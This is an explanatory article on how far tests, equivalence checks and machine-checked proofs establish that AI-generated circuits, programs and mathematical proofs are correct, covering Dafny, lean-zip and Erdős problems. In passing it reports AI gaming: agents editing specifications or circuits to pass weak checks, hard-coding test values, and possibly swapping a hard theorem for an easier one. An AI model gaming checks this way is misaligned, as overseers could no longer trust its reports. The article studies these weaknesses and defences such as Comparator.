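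4. For circuits with a state, the software also has to consider what happens over time. It shows that the circuits agree after a reset, and then that if they agree at one tick, they agree at the next.

For the faulty four-state circuit, an equivalence check would look for a sequence such as 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, even if no tester had thought of it. But Ghorab and colleagues check at most 30 clock ticks, because going further takes much more computing, and they note that this may miss a difference that appears only later. The circuits must also start from comparable states.

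The researchers applied both kinds of check to designs from Tiny Tapeout, a programme through which students, hobbyists and engineers share the cost of having small chips made. They removed one module, or component, from each design, gave a language model the rest, and asked it to write the missing module. The benchmark has 1,114 such tasks.

Generated modules that compiled passed the projects' own testbenches 95% to 97% of the time, but the strongest models tested produced a module equivalent to the original in only 19% to 23% of all tasks. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, produced a module that compiled in about 87 of every 100 tasks and an equivalent one in 23. If 95% of its compiled modules passed their testbenches, about 82 passed, and 59 of those were not shown to match the original.

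The testbenches were so lenient mainly because they checked very little. To catch a fault, a testbench must exercise the faulty part of the circuit and check the result it affects. The typical testbench exercised about 67% of the design and contained a single assertion, a statement that compares an output with its expected value. Only about 26% of the testbenches had more than one assertion and exercised at least 80% of the design. The chips came from an educational programme, so commercial testbenches may well be more thorough.

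A failed equivalence check can reflect the limits of the automatic procedure rather than a difference between the circuits. Before the experiment, the researchers used the procedure to compare each original module with itself, which should always succeed. It worked for only 1,114 of 3,062 modules, and they dropped the rest. This reduces the problem but may not eliminate it, because a generated module can be harder to analyse than the original even if it behaves identically.

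A real difference from the original is not necessarily a fault either. The models received no written specification and had to infer what the missing module did from the parts around it, which may not always have contained enough information. Two modules could also differ only on inputs that the rest of the chip never sends. The figure of 19% to 23% therefore measures how often the models reproduced the original behaviour, and the share of modules that would have worked in their chips may be higher. The models were open-weight (downloadable by anyone) and dated from 2025 or earlier, so the figure is limited evidence about the best systems of 2026. The weakness of the testbenches, however, doesn't depend on which model wrote the circuit.

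### Where the reference comes from

An equivalence check is most useful when engineers rewrite a circuit they already trust, for example to make it smaller or faster. The old circuit is the reference, and the new one must behave the same way. But a request for a new circuit usually comes with no earlier version to compare against.

One answer is to have a language model generate the reference too, as Tan and colleagues did with their Python programs. Language models write Python better than Verilog because their training data contains far more of it. GPT-4's Python programs were still wrong for 1.4% to 6% of the problems, depending on the collection. The Python and the Verilog also come from the same description, so if both models misinterpret it in the same way, the two versions will agree and the Verilog will pass the testbench.

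A reference can also be right in one sense and wrong in another. The Python program printed in *AutoVeriFix* for the four-state circuit takes its output from the state it is leaving, not the one it is entering. For the seven test inputs it gives a 1 at the fifth tick:

| Tick | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| State after the tick | B | B | C | D | C | A | B |
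| Output in that state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output of the Python program | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A correct circuit passes if the testbench reads its output just before each clock tick, but fails if the testbench reads it just after. An AI system told to repair the failing circuit would delay its output by one tick to make the test pass. The altered circuit would then also pass an equivalence check against a reference with the same delay.

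## What does a machine-checked proof of generated code establish?

New code usually has no trusted version to compare it with in an equivalence check, but a verifier can still check it if somebody writes a formal specification of the results it should produce.

### How a verifier works

Dafny, which Rustan Leino presented in 2010, is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Programmers write the specification next to the code. This is the repaired largest-number program in Dafny:

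```
method Largest(numbers: seq<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires |numbers| > 0
  ensures best in numbers
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |numbers| ==> numbers[k] <= best
{
  best := numbers[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |numbers|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |numbers|
    invariant best in numbers
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> numbers[k] <= best
  {
    if numbers[i] > best { best := numbers[i]; }
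    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which limits the inputs to lists with at least one number. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which require that `best` is in the list and that no number in the list is larger than `best`. Only one value can satisfy both postconditions, because if two numbers did, neither could be larger than the other.

Dafny checks a program without running it. It translates the code and the specification into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a solver that tries to prove that no permitted input breaks a condition.

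Loops need extra help because they can run any number of times. The `invariant` lines state facts that should hold before and after every pass through the loop. Here, `best` is in the list, and none of the numbers examined so far is larger. Dafny then proves three things:

1. The invariants hold before the loop starts. At that point `best` is the first number, which is in the list and is the only number examined so far.
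2. If the invariants hold before a pass, they hold after it. A larger number replaces `best`, and a smaller one leaves it alone.
3. When the loop ends, the invariants imply the postconditions, because the numbers examined so far are now the whole list.

This is a proof by induction, so it covers lists of any length. Dafny also proves that the loop eventually stops and that the program never reads past the end of the list, even if the specification doesn't mention either.

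If `best` started at 0, the first step would fail because 0 may not be in the list, so Dafny would reject the program that passed both of its tests. Dafny can also reject correct code. Without the last invariant, for example, it would reject the correct version of this program because it would have too little information to complete the proof.

The proof doesn't cover the empty list. Any Dafny code that calls `Largest` must prove that its list isn't empty, but a Python program that calls a translated version can pass it an empty list without that check. The specification doesn't define what should happen then, but the assumption is at least written in a line that a reviewer can read.

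### Proving that the largest number is 0

A much shorter program can also pass the verifier:

```
method Largest(numbers: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |numbers| > 0
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to this one. A program returns 0 for the input [5, 3, 7], and Dafny accepts it because the postcondition requires only that the result not be negative. The proof is valid, but it establishes almost nothing that the user wanted.

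This postcondition is also over-strict. The right answer for [-4, -2] is -2, which is negative, so Dafny would reject the correct program. The following table shows which programs a verifier could prove under different postconditions:

| Postcondition | Always returns 0 | Starts `best` at 0 | Starts `best` at the first number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is not negative | Yes | Yes | No |
| The result is in the list | No | No | Yes |
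| No number in the list is larger than the result | No | Yes | Yes |
| The result is in the list and no number is larger | No | No | Yes |

A specification that requires only that the result be in the list gives the right verdict on all three programs, but it would also accept a program that always returned the first number.

Suppose a coding agent has written a correct program that sometimes returns a negative result, but the specification forbids negative results. The agent can pass verification only by making the program wrong. If it is also allowed to edit the specification, it can instead delete any condition it can't prove.

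Any code satisfies a vacuous specification. A specification can be vacuous because its postcondition is `true`, or because no input satisfies its precondition, such as a requirement that a list be both empty and non-empty. In the second case, every postcondition holds for all permitted inputs because there aren't any, so Dafny will accept whatever code follows.

### Verified programs without postconditions

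Research on AI-generated verified code often reports a single figure, the share of programs that the verifier accepted. Vempaty and colleagues argue that this figure runs together three questions:

- Does the verifier accept the program?
- Does the proof refer to the specification?
- Does the specification match what the user required?

To see how much the answers differ, they reproduced a system by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula in which a language model writes Dafny code and software translates it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate ten programs for each problem in three collections of short programming exercises.

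They answered the second question with a simple automatic check. The specification is in one file and the program in another, and the check looks for at least one postcondition in the program that mentions a condition or function defined in the specification file. It takes less than a hundredth of a second per component.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
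| Programs that Dafny accepted | 1,625 (99.1%) | 2,217 (97.2%) | 9,731 (92.2%) |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs whose postconditions refer to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition stating what the result should be. Dafny still proved that their loops ended and that they never read past the end of a list, but not that they returned the right result.

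The model was following the original system's prompt, which includes an example with no postcondition, followed by a main program that lists expected answers in `expect` statements. Dafny checks these statements when the program runs but assumes they are true during verification. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the single "verified" figure rather than the system, whose prompt did not call for postconditions.

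The check for references can reject a complete specification and accept a meaningless one. For a program that doubles a number, the postcondition `result == 2 * x` is a complete specification, but it fails the check because it doesn't use a name from the specification file. A condition defined as always true passes if it has a name in that file. So 1.9% isn't the share of programs with a meaningful proof. The 94.7% without postconditions is more informative because it doesn't depend on where the specification is written.

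Of the 1,640 programs written for HumanEval, 1,519 passed its ordinary tests, but only 1,270 passed HumanEval+, which adds more tests for the same problems. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the programs (99.1%), so at least 355 of those it accepted, or 22%, must have failed the larger set. The acceptance rate alone gave no reason to expect so many failures.

On HumanEval, programs with postconditions passed the tests 80.2% of the time, compared with 94.2% for programs without them. This doesn't show that writing specifications harms code, because the smaller group has only 86 programs and the model may have added postconditions mainly to harder problems. Vempaty and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from the difference.

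### When the proof does refer to a specification

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, VCG, which divides the work among seven AI agents. One agent writes the specification, another writes the program, and a third revises the program until Dafny accepts it and it passes a check that it refers to the specification. They built that check after an internal audit in which about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted did not refer to the specification. They caution that they would need the original records to confirm that estimate.

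For this test they translated the verified code into Rust, a language used for systems software, and counted a program as fully verified only if every component had passed. They then ran tests that the agents hadn't seen:

| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest (LeetCode problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Fully verified but failed the hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

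A wrong specification is one explanation for these failures. The translation into Rust could also have changed a program's behaviour, or the code connecting the program to the tests could be faulty. The tests themselves may be wrong, as OpenAI found in SWE-bench. Vempaty and colleagues did not determine how many failures each cause accounts for.

Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that were fully verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535, or 41%, also passed the benchmark's own checking procedure. That procedure checks a program's preconditions and postconditions as well as its code and proof. Since the other programs had working code and an accepted proof, many of them probably had faulty specifications. Someone who later changed one of those programs and relied on its specification to catch mistakes could be misled.

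The results come from one family of models and short exercises. VCG fully verified only 52% of the programs it attempted on MBPP-Rust and 22% on VeriContest, so the error rates apply only to the programs it could verify. Larger programs have more requirements that a specification can miss, but this experiment doesn't measure how often specifications miss them.

### Specifications written from the code

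A language model can write the specification for existing code. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, trained small models to do this, partly because writing specifications takes people so long. They cite an estimate that two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to write specifications for 50 entry-level programs.

The small models' training data came mostly from Python programs that Claude had translated into Dafny. Claude added a specification to each, and when Dafny rejected the result, the software sent the error messages back to Claude for correction, up to ten times. The small models then learned by trial and error, with Dafny's verification results as part of the feedback.

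Dafny's acceptance alone would be a poor reward signal, because Dafny accepts `ensures true` as easily as a complete specification. Yan and colleagues therefore also compared the strength of each accepted specification with that of a reference. They categorized programs whose specification was stronger than the reference separately from those that Dafny had only accepted.

Even a very strong specification can be wrong if it is derived from the code, because it may include the code's bugs as required behaviour. For example, the program that starts `best` at 0 returns the largest number in the list, or 0 if every number is negative. A specification that describes this behaviour gives exactly one answer for every non-empty list, and Dafny could prove that the program meets it, even though 0 is the wrong answer for a list of negative numbers.

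Yan and colleagues recognise this limit. They propose writing one specification from the request and another from the code, independently, and then checking whether the two are equivalent. This check would expose the fault in the largest-number program, unless whoever formalised the request had made the same mistake. Their experiments cover only the part that starts from the code.

### The proof of lean-zip

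Exercises like these are tiny compared with the software people depend on. The best-known attempt at something larger is lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib. Kim Morrison started the project in February 2026, and Claude wrote most of it. Morrison is an engineer at the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs.

According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), Claude had contributed about 650 merged pull requests by late April. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, described the method in February in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). He wrote that Claude first produced a readable version of zlib in Lean, which passed the original library's tests. It then proved theorems about the code and started on a faster version, which it was to prove equivalent to the readable one.

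The main theorem concerns a round trip. For any data *d* smaller than 1 GiB (about 1.07 billion bytes) and any compression level *l*,

decompress(compress(*d*, *l*)) = *d*.

As with Dijkstra's multiplier, there are far too many possible inputs for tests to establish this.

De Moura explains that Claude gave the program a fixed allowance of steps, which made the proof easier, and picked a limit on the data size to fit that allowance. The limit doesn't reflect what users need, and the plain-language requirement doesn't include one (AI Engineer, 2026). A later version of the theorem, in slides that Lean's developers presented in June, lets the caller choose the maximum size.

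The round-trip requirement is also weaker than it looks. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. It does not guarantee that other programs can read the compressed files. For that, lean-zip relies on further theorems about its parts and on the tests it inherited from zlib. The theorem covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, but a decompression program must also handle damaged files and files that attackers have built to break it.

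### What 105 million runs found

The April 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to see whether it crashes or misuses memory. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn the code had been verified and give up early, then asked Claude to attack it. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the software 105,823,818 times.

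They found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but they exposed two other problems.

One bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, the code that opens ZIP files. Nobody had written any theorems about this code. A ZIP file's header records the size of its contents, and the reader tried to allocate that much memory without checking the recorded size against the actual file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) could crash the program.

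The other was in the Lean runtime, the software that manages memory and files while a Lean program runs. When a program requests memory, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. If the request is close to the largest number that 64 bits can hold, the sum wraps round to about 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes for data that may be far larger, and the excess can overwrite other memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and so potentially any Lean program that read files in this way.

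Neither fault contradicts the round-trip theorem. The theorem doesn't cover archives, and like every proof about a Lean program, it assumes the runtime is correct. Some readers therefore objected to the post's title, since no one had proved the faulty parts correct in Lean. They also pointed out that the runtime is separate from the part of Lean that checks proofs, so the runtime fault gave no reason to doubt the theorem.

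They were right about the theorem, but a crash matters to a person who opens a malicious ZIP file, whichever module it occurs in. The claims made for lean-zip had also been broad. De Moura summed it up in *Lean* (2026), a set of slides from March, as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input", although even the theorem excluded inputs of 1 GiB or more. The fuzzing counts against descriptions like that one. The blogger did not treat it as a case against verification, and called the lack of memory faults in the application code remarkable.

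The proofs' contribution to that good result is harder to judge. Lean's design prevents many memory errors even in programs without theorems, and Claude, which didn't know about the proofs, also credited the language for the code's safety. Most of the tools looked for crashes and memory errors, so they would have missed a program that silently returned the wrong data, which is the kind of error the round-trip theorem rules out.

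A similar pattern appeared in 2011, when Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs. One of the compilers was CompCert, much of which has a machine-checked proof. According to the blog post, they found faults in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages. John Regehr (2026), who helped create Csmith, noticed the same parallel.

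### What a proof takes on trust

The trusted computing base is the set of components that a proof assumes to be correct. For a program that runs in Lean, it includes the proof checker, the compiler, the runtime, the operating system and the hardware. Dafny users also trust Z3 and the software that translates Dafny into other languages. In the experiments with Li and colleagues' system, 209 of the LiveCodeBench programs that Dafny had accepted could not be compiled into Python. Unlike those failures, a translation error that changed a program's behaviour might go unnoticed.

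Lean's developers try to keep its proof checker, called the kernel, small. Claude or any other tool can search for a proof by any method, but the result counts only if the kernel accepts every step. De Moura puts the kernel's size at a few thousand lines, short enough for people to examine completely. Other groups have written their own kernels in different programming languages, so users can check a proof with more than one kernel.

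Even a small proof-checking kernel can have faults. In July, Lean (2026) announced that it had repaired a kernel fault that could let a malicious program get any false statement accepted. An independent checker, nanoda, did not share that fault. But Lean's release notes describe another kernel fault that let a false proof through, and nanoda accepted that proof too, even though different people had written the two checkers in different languages. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported a fault outside the kernel, since repaired, that made a false proof appear valid.

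Someone has to exploit faults like these deliberately or hit an unusual case by accident, so they are no reason to doubt most existing proofs. They matter more when the proofs come from an AI system that has learned to get past its checks, as some coding agents have with tests. Running several checkers and keeping them up to date is an easy precaution, but it doesn't protect against a weak specification. Every checker will correctly accept a valid proof of a weak statement, such as that 0 is not negative.

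### De Moura's case for proof

De Moura argues that AI has changed whether proving software correct is worth the effort. People rarely did it because it took too long. Yan and colleagues cite a figure of about 20 person-years for the proof of seL4, a small operating-system core. If AI can write proofs with little human effort, programmers who no longer read all their generated code can demand a proof of it instead.

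He also writes that a proof, unlike tests, "cannot be gamed", because it covers all inputs. An agent can fit its code to any fixed set of tests, and he alleges that a C compiler written by Claude hard-codes values to pass them. But a proof prevents gaming only once the specification is fixed and correct. A proof about the program that returns 0 also covers all inputs, and an agent that chooses its own specification can make the proof as easy as it likes.

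One of his examples is a cryptographic library whose running time depends on a secret key, so an attacker can learn the key by timing it. Tests of the output would miss this fault. Trying to prove that the running time doesn't depend on the key would expose it, but someone has to ask for that proof. The agent's rewrite of Django's password check revealed which accounts existed through its response times, and a proof that it gave the right answer for every password would not have caught the problem.

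His stronger argument is about assumptions. If the same misunderstanding shapes both the code and its tests, every test passes. To write a theorem, people have to state their assumptions, and an attempted proof fails if those assumptions don't support the conclusion. For example, an AI system chose the size limit in the lean-zip theorem arbitrarily, but the limit appears in the theorem itself, where AI Engineer and others could spot it. A similar limit in thousands of lines of ordinary code might have gone unnoticed for years.

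Proving can't reveal a requirement that nobody stated. For example, no proof attempt failed for lean-zip's archive reader because nobody had tried to prove anything about it. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, suggests that the verifier should check the answer and people should check the question. De Moura largely agrees that specification will become engineers' main work, and he accepts that deciding what counts as correct is not purely technical.

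He suggests using a simple program as the specification to make that work easier. People and AI write a slow version that is obviously right, and the AI then writes a fast one and proves that the two always agree. For the largest-number request, the slow version could sort the list and return the last number. Almost anyone could review that, and it would handle negative numbers correctly. But an empty list has no last number, so the slow version would stop with an error. The proof would require the fast version to do the same, even though nobody had decided that it should.

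## Can a correct proof answer the wrong question?

In mathematics, the statement to be proved serves as the specification. A proof can be correct and still leave the original question open if it proves the wrong statement. This can happen often. When AI systems began to solve the Erdős problems, many of the problem statements turned out to be ambiguous or faulty.

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in his papers and letters. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website to collect them. It listed 1,217 problems in September 2026, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Erdős sometimes worded a problem unclearly, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each, so some entries are Bloom's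 interpretation of what Erdős meant.

### Stating a problem in Lean

Before Lean can check a solution, someone has to formalise the problem, which means rewriting its statement in Lean's language with every term defined. Take the Erdős–Straus conjecture, number 242 in the collection, which nobody has yet proved. For every whole number *n* greater than 2, it claims that there are positive whole numbers *x* < *y* < *z* for which 4/*n* = 1/*x* + 1/*y* + 1/*z*. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. A first attempt to state this in Lean might look like this:

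```
theorem erdos_straus (n : ℕ) (h : n > 2) :
    ∃ x y z : ℕ, 1 ≤ x ∧ x < y ∧ y < z ∧
      4 / n = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z
```

The symbol `ℕ` stands for the whole numbers from 0 up, and `∃` means "there exist". Lean rounds down when it divides one value of type `ℕ` by another, so the code does not state the conjecture it resembles. When *n* is 5, Lean evaluates 4/5 as 0, and the numbers 2, 3 and 4 satisfy the equation because 0 = 0 + 0 + 0. They also work for every larger *n*, while 1, 2 and 3 work when *n* is 3 or 4. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, but the real conjecture would remain open. Writing `(4 / n : ℚ)` instead of `4 / n` makes Lean use fractions and restores the intended question.

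*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of unsolved problems written in Lean and maintained by Google DeepMind, sorts unfaithful statements by where the error arose. The rounding mistake is a translation error, since the original wording was clear. Other errors arise because the problem is underspecified and the person formalising it has to fill in missing details. In the remaining cases, the source's wording does not match what its author meant. An expert in Lean can often repair a translation error alone, but correcting a faulty source usually requires someone who knows that area of mathematics.

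### 63 correct answers, 13 to the intended problem

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt at all 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open in December 2025. The team used Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini Deep Think model. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, so people had to judge them.

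Aletheia's own verifier first reduced the 700 responses to 212 that might be correct. Mathematicians then examined these. They marked 12 as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended, and graded the other 200:

| Grade | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

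Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 therefore solved something other than what Erdős had in mind. Of the remaining 13, five pointed to solutions already in print, three matched solutions the team later found in the literature, and five seemed to be new answers to all or part of a problem.

Most of the 50 went wrong because the researchers had not given Aletheia the explanations on Bloom's website of how the site uses certain technical terms. One such term is "convolution", a way of combining two sequences. To get the sixth number in the result, additive convolution uses pairs of positions that add up to 6, such as 2 and 4, while Dirichlet convolution uses pairs that multiply to 6, such as 2 and 3. Both meanings are standard, and a problem that is hard under one may be trivial under the other. In other cases, the website or Erdős's paper contained a copying mistake or left something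 out, which made the problem too easy.

An AI system is much more likely to solve a problem that a mistake has made easy, so faulty statements are overrepresented among its successes. Their share of all 700 statements could be well below four in five. If 70 of the 700 had an easy unintended reading, and the system solved 70% of those but only 2% of the other 630, it would produce 49 correct answers to the wrong question and about 13 to the right one. These rates are invented, but the totals are close to the real ones. If the system could solve 20% of the other 630, it would answer 126 of them correctly, and the 49 would be a minority. Stronger systems may therefore have a lower share of misdirected proofs than Aletheia did, even if nobody corrects the statements.

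Checking the proofs in Lean could have caught the 137 flawed ones. Lean would have accepted the other 50 if whoever formalised the problems had interpreted them as Aletheia did.

### Mistakes in Erdős's own papers

Many of the misdirected answers were trivial, which gave reviewers a reason to be suspicious. They had no such reason with Problem 75. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to give every two joined points different colours. The problem is whether a graph can have chromatic number ℵ₁ (the smallest uncountable infinity) while all its large finite parts contain many points with no lines between them. More exactly, for any ε > 0, every part with *n* points must contain more than *n*^(1−ε) such points once *n* is large enough.

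Aletheia correctly answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. A second DeepMind model solved a stronger version that Erdős had also posed. Outside experts then told the team that the listed problem was not the intended one. Bloom's website had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős had misstated it. He had stated it correctly in a 1982 paper with two colleagues and in another 1995 paper.

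Feng and colleagues point out that the stronger version omits the condition that the whole graph must have only ℵ₁ points. The second model's proof builds a graph with more than ℵ₁ points, so it does not answer the corrected question.

Problem 124 had a similar history. In November 2025 Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic, proved it in Lean without human help. When Nguyễn (2025) reported the proof on the Lean community's forum in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was right.

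Bloom then explained that Erdős had published two versions of the problem. The harder one is in a 1996 paper he wrote with three others. Two problem collections from 1997 omit one of its conditions, which makes the problem easier, and Aristotle had solved this easier version. Bloom accepted the proof as a correct answer to a question Erdős had asked, but put its difficulty at the level of a mathematics competition.

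It is unclear which version Erdős meant in 1997. Bloom speculated that he may have had the harder one in mind and written it down wrongly. But the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution either, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. Reviewers of most software can ask the user what was intended, but here they can only compare the surviving papers.

### One word, three answers

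Sometimes the source contains a word with several meanings rather than a mistake. Part of problem 741 depends on the "density" of a set of whole numbers, which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to the set, calculated by taking the share among the numbers from 1 to *N* and letting *N* grow.

For some sets, that share never converges. Numbers with an odd number of digits make up 91% of the numbers up to 999 but only 9% of those up to 9,999, and their share keeps swinging between about these two values as *N* grows. The set has an upper density of 10/11 and a lower density of 1/11, but no exact density.

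In 2026, a DeepMind agent worked through 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine of them, including statements from problem 741. The answer to that problem depends on which definition of density is used. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the agent disproved the relevant part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version with lower density is still open. Stating the problem in Lean requires choosing a definition, which exposes the ambiguity but doesn't show which definition Erdős intended. Bloom's website now marks the problem as solved.

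### Fixing the statement in advance

FrontierMath Erdős is a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI published with Bloom in September 2026. It contains 68 conjectures, which Bloom chose for their difficulty and interest. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean.

The benchmark takes 50 of its problem statements from the Formal Conjectures collection. When the collection had several versions of a problem, Bloom picked the most representative one. An AI pipeline formalised the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each result against the original. If a problem was not well defined, he chose the question closest to its spirit, usually the hardest one.

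An agent under pressure to succeed might still try to swap the question for an easier one. The benchmark guards against this with Comparator, a checking program from Lean's developers. It receives the trusted statement and the agent's submission, compiles them separately, and accepts the submission only if it meets these conditions:

- The theorem it proves is identical to the trusted statement. An agent could not replace the fractions in the Erdős–Straus conjecture with rounded division.
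- Every definition that the statement relies on is also identical. An agent could not keep the wording and change what `/` means.
- The proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, so an agent cannot simply declare the conjecture true.
- Lean's kernel accepts the complete proof when Comparator runs it again from the beginning.

This shows that the proof establishes the formal statement, provided that the kernel, Comparator and its isolated environment all work properly. Whether the formal statement matches Erdős's question still depends on people having read both correctly. Bloom knows the problems as well as anyone, but Epoch AI cautions that its own staff are "not Lean experts" and that errors may exist, and says it is looking for more specialists to review the statements.

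A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures on a budget of $300 each, and four other models resolved none. Further attempts, many with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five. This low success rate is mildly reassuring, because the models would probably have resolved more if many of the statements had been as easy as the rounded version of Erdős–Straus. But it is not evidence against mistakes that make a conjecture harder than intended, because those look like ordinary failures.

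The maintainers of Formal Conjectures use the same clue. They periodically run AI systems on the collection, and the results can lead them to revise a statement. Reviewing a formal statement can also improve the ordinary-language original. *Formal Conjectures* reports that after several attempts to formalise problem 978, mathematicians refined the ordinary-language version too.

Repeated failure to prove a statement can also be a warning that the statement is false. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of the theory of machine learning, three false statements survived several rounds of AI review. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples. The project recommends having people review every statement before anyone attempts a proof, and rereading the statement when attempts keep failing.

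### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

Researchers usually publish a written argument for people to read, with a Lean proof as evidence that it is correct. Even if the Lean statement is faithful, the proof and the written argument may still use different reasoning.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that the polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked for that argument in Lean. The proof was based on the claim that *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which fails at *x* = 0, where *p* is 1 but the product is −1. The model returned a valid Lean proof using the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The theorem was true and Lean had verified it, but the written proof was still wrong.

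*Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) reports that Aristotle had already completed a Lean version of a proof drafted by ChatGPT when the researchers found a gap in the draft. To understand why the Lean version worked, they had to translate it back into ordinary mathematics. Aristotle had replaced a faulty definition with one that worked.

The most prominent case is OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The company announced it in September 2026 with a written paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues found that some steps differ between the two. In one estimate, the paper limits the size of a result's first *m* derivatives (rates of change) using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof takes a different route.

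They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The main theorem would then still hold. But mathematicians also use intermediate results from papers, and anyone who used the *m* + 4 estimate would be relying on a result that the Lean theorems Bastounis and colleagues examined do not establish.

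### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

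A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a central argument. It also revised 14 more, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Some revisions repaired proofs, while others corrected claims or clarified their conditions. A Lean proof can expose a sign error, but it can expose a wrong claim only if someone compares the Lean statement with the one in the manuscript.

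Reporters have not established whether anyone made that comparison for the 722 manuscripts. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the results, but the group has not endorsed them, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

More is public about an earlier release of ten results in August. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that an accompanying file listed the twelve main Lean statements by name, so a reader could check those instead of 249 pages of mathematics. The file gave their review status as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that AI agents had checked them. OpenAI may have followed a different procedure in October.

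For some of the manuscripts, there may be no human intent to compare with. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of certain questions, which were highly specialised or ran against expert opinion, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the model did choose the questions, a reviewer can still check that each Lean statement matches its manuscript, but must also decide whether the question was worth asking. Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant.

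## How can a formal specification be compared with what was meant?

To check whether a Lean statement matches an Erdős problem, a mathematician has to read both. Reviewers of a program specification can also try it on particular inputs and outputs to see which ones it accepts.

### Faithful, weak and over-strict specifications

Let *I* be the set of all pairs (*x*, *y*) in which *x* is an input the program should handle and *y* is an output the user would accept for it. For the largest-number request, *I* contains ([5, 3, 7], 7) but not ([5, 3, 7], 5). Let *F* be the set of pairs that the formal specification accepts. The specification is faithful if *F* = *I*. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. A specification is weak if *F* contains a pair outside *I*, and over-strict if *F* lacks a pair that is in *I*. It can be both. For example, "The result is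 not negative" wrongly accepts 0 for [5, 3, 7] and wrongly rejects -2 for [-4, -2].

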